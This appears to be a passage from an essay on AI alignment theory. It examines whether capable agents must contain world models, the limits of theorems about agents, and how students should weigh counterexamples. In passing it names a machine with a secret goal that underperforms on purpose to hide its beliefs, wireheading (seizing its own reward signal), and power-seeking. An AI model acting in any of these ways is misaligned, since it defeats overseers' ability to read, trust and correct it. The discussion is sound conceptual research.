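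Richens and colleagues write, suggestively, that the agent "must have learned" a model, which is encoded in its policy. The theorem shows that if a rule for acting does well enough on these goals, one can calculate the environment's probabilities from the rule. This holds however someone built or trained the agent, so the theorem is very general but can't be used to identify a memory, a network or any other place to look for the model.

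Levine gives a restatement of this kind, writing that the agent must contain a model "in the sense that its policy alone determines" the probabilities. Levine also notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model internally. Despite this care, the same survey repeats the usual gloss of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result by presenting it as a coherence theorem.

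In a toy case, two robots make the same bets. One stores the number 0.7 and works out the odds whenever it has to bet. The other stores only a list of 101 answers, one for each k from 0 to 100. The first 70 are "blue" and the other 31 are "red", so one can recover 0.7 by counting the blue answers and dividing by 100. Because the robots make the same bets, the procedure extracts the same probability from both, even though only the first robot stores that number.

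The list can fairly be called a model in another format if "contain" means only that the information is there, which is how Richens and colleagues use it. But people who hope to read a machine's beliefs usually want to find a part that stands for the door's reliability and that the machine uses whenever the door matters. If we change 0.7 to 0.2 in the first robot, all its bets about the door change accordingly. No single entry on the second robot's list has that effect.

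However, no real machine could store a list with a separate answer for every goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. A network that did well on all of them would have to compress its answers, and tracking probabilities is an obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to expect something like a model inside a capable network. But it is a bridging premise, because it concerns storage and learning and isn't part of the proof. The proof only requires the agent to do well on a small subset of the goals, and those answers might fit on a list.

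Some real systems also violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out a house where doors lock behind the robot or where shutdown is permanent. So it doesn't apply to the example with three endings that illustrated the power-seeking results. It also assumes that we can give the agent any of the goals and that the agent will pursue them competently. Levine notes that if we know neither an agent's goal nor its model, many pairs of the two will fit its behaviour. People would most want to read the beliefs of a machine with a secret goal, but such a machine might bet badly on purpose, and the procedure could then produce false probabilities.

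Asking the two robots for more bets would not tell us which of them stores the number. We would need to find a part that seems to represent the door, alter it, and see whether the robot changes its behaviour wherever the door matters. We could also loosen the real door and let the robot push it a few times while pursuing one goal. If it then also made better choices when pursuing quite different goals, it would probably be storing what it knew about the door in one place.

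### When doubt becomes a habit

Every theorem about agents makes some unrealistic assumptions, so a student who has learned to find them can easily dismiss any theorem. When Richens and colleagues published theirs, an obvious complaint was that it covered only agents that never act at random and can see the whole state of the environment. Cifuentes, of Dovetail Research, has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state.

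The estimates from a random agent are less accurate, and its failure rate must be below one half. In the door example, an agent that chose its button by tossing a fair coin would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but we would learn nothing from its bets. The conclusion otherwise holds, so the complaint was correct but mattered little, as with the gently bent coins that still came up heads about half the time. The doubt about where the model is stored remains, because Cifuentes too works only from the agent's answers. After finding a false assumption, a student should ask whether someone could repair it and whether the conclusion would change.

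Hebbar's questions include a similar step. After examining the arguments that a proposal will fail, applicants have to suggest a change that would get around one of them. If they don't expect the change to work, they must say whether similar attempts might succeed or whether a fundamental obstacle prevents it.

Another of his problems is unrealistic on purpose. It gives applicants a computer with infinite speed and memory, and it replaces human values with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Applicants must describe, preferably in something close to code, a scheme that would produce a machine with this goal. The purpose is to find out what remains difficult without the limits on computing or the need to specify human values. Turner had defended his study of optimal agents similarly, as a "relaxed problem" to solve before the real one.

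People can also mistake a criticism for a prediction. Demski's example is wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. A newcomer might think researchers are confident that machines trained with rewards will do this. Demski regards it as a Breaker's counterexample, meaning only that rewards alone can't rule it out. Similarly, a careless reader of Thornley's essay could conclude that advanced AI won't maximise expected utility, but that claim would need a separate argument.

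A commenter objected that Demski's game encourages people to treat speculative dangers as settled and to abandon good ideas too early. For example, researchers might reward an AI for approaching diamonds. Breaker says that the AI might learn to care about the process that gives the reward, so the researchers give up on simple training and look for something far more complicated. But they could have run experiments to find out which goal the AI learns and under what conditions. Demski replied that Builder is free to make this argument to Breaker. He suspected that people go wrong by treating counterexamples as decisive, when they should return to rejected ideas if the alternatives start to look bad.

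Commenters discussing Ngo's questions to Yudkowsky raised the issue of who has to show whether a theory applies to AI. One thought that asking why a theory hadn't made more predictions was a shortcut. In this commenter's view, a critic should pick a part of the theory, explain how AI differs from the cases where it works, and show that the difference undermines the conclusion. Another replied that anyone who applies an idea to a new subject has to justify doing so. Both demands are reasonable. Someone who uses a theorem to make a claim about AI should state the premises that connect the two, and a critic who rejects the claim should say which premise fails.

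How much doubt to encourage depends on the student. Shimi thought a warning about too much formalisation could harm people who already distrust it, and advised researchers from philosophy and most of the social sciences to build more mathematical models. The mathematics needn't be advanced, and Shimi's examples of good formal work include Turner's use of simple symmetries to study power-seeking. A mentor might therefore ask a computer scientist who trusts proofs too readily to find a machine that breaks one of Turner's assumptions, and ask a philosopher who distrusts them to swap the rewards at A and B and check that going right wins at least as often as going left.
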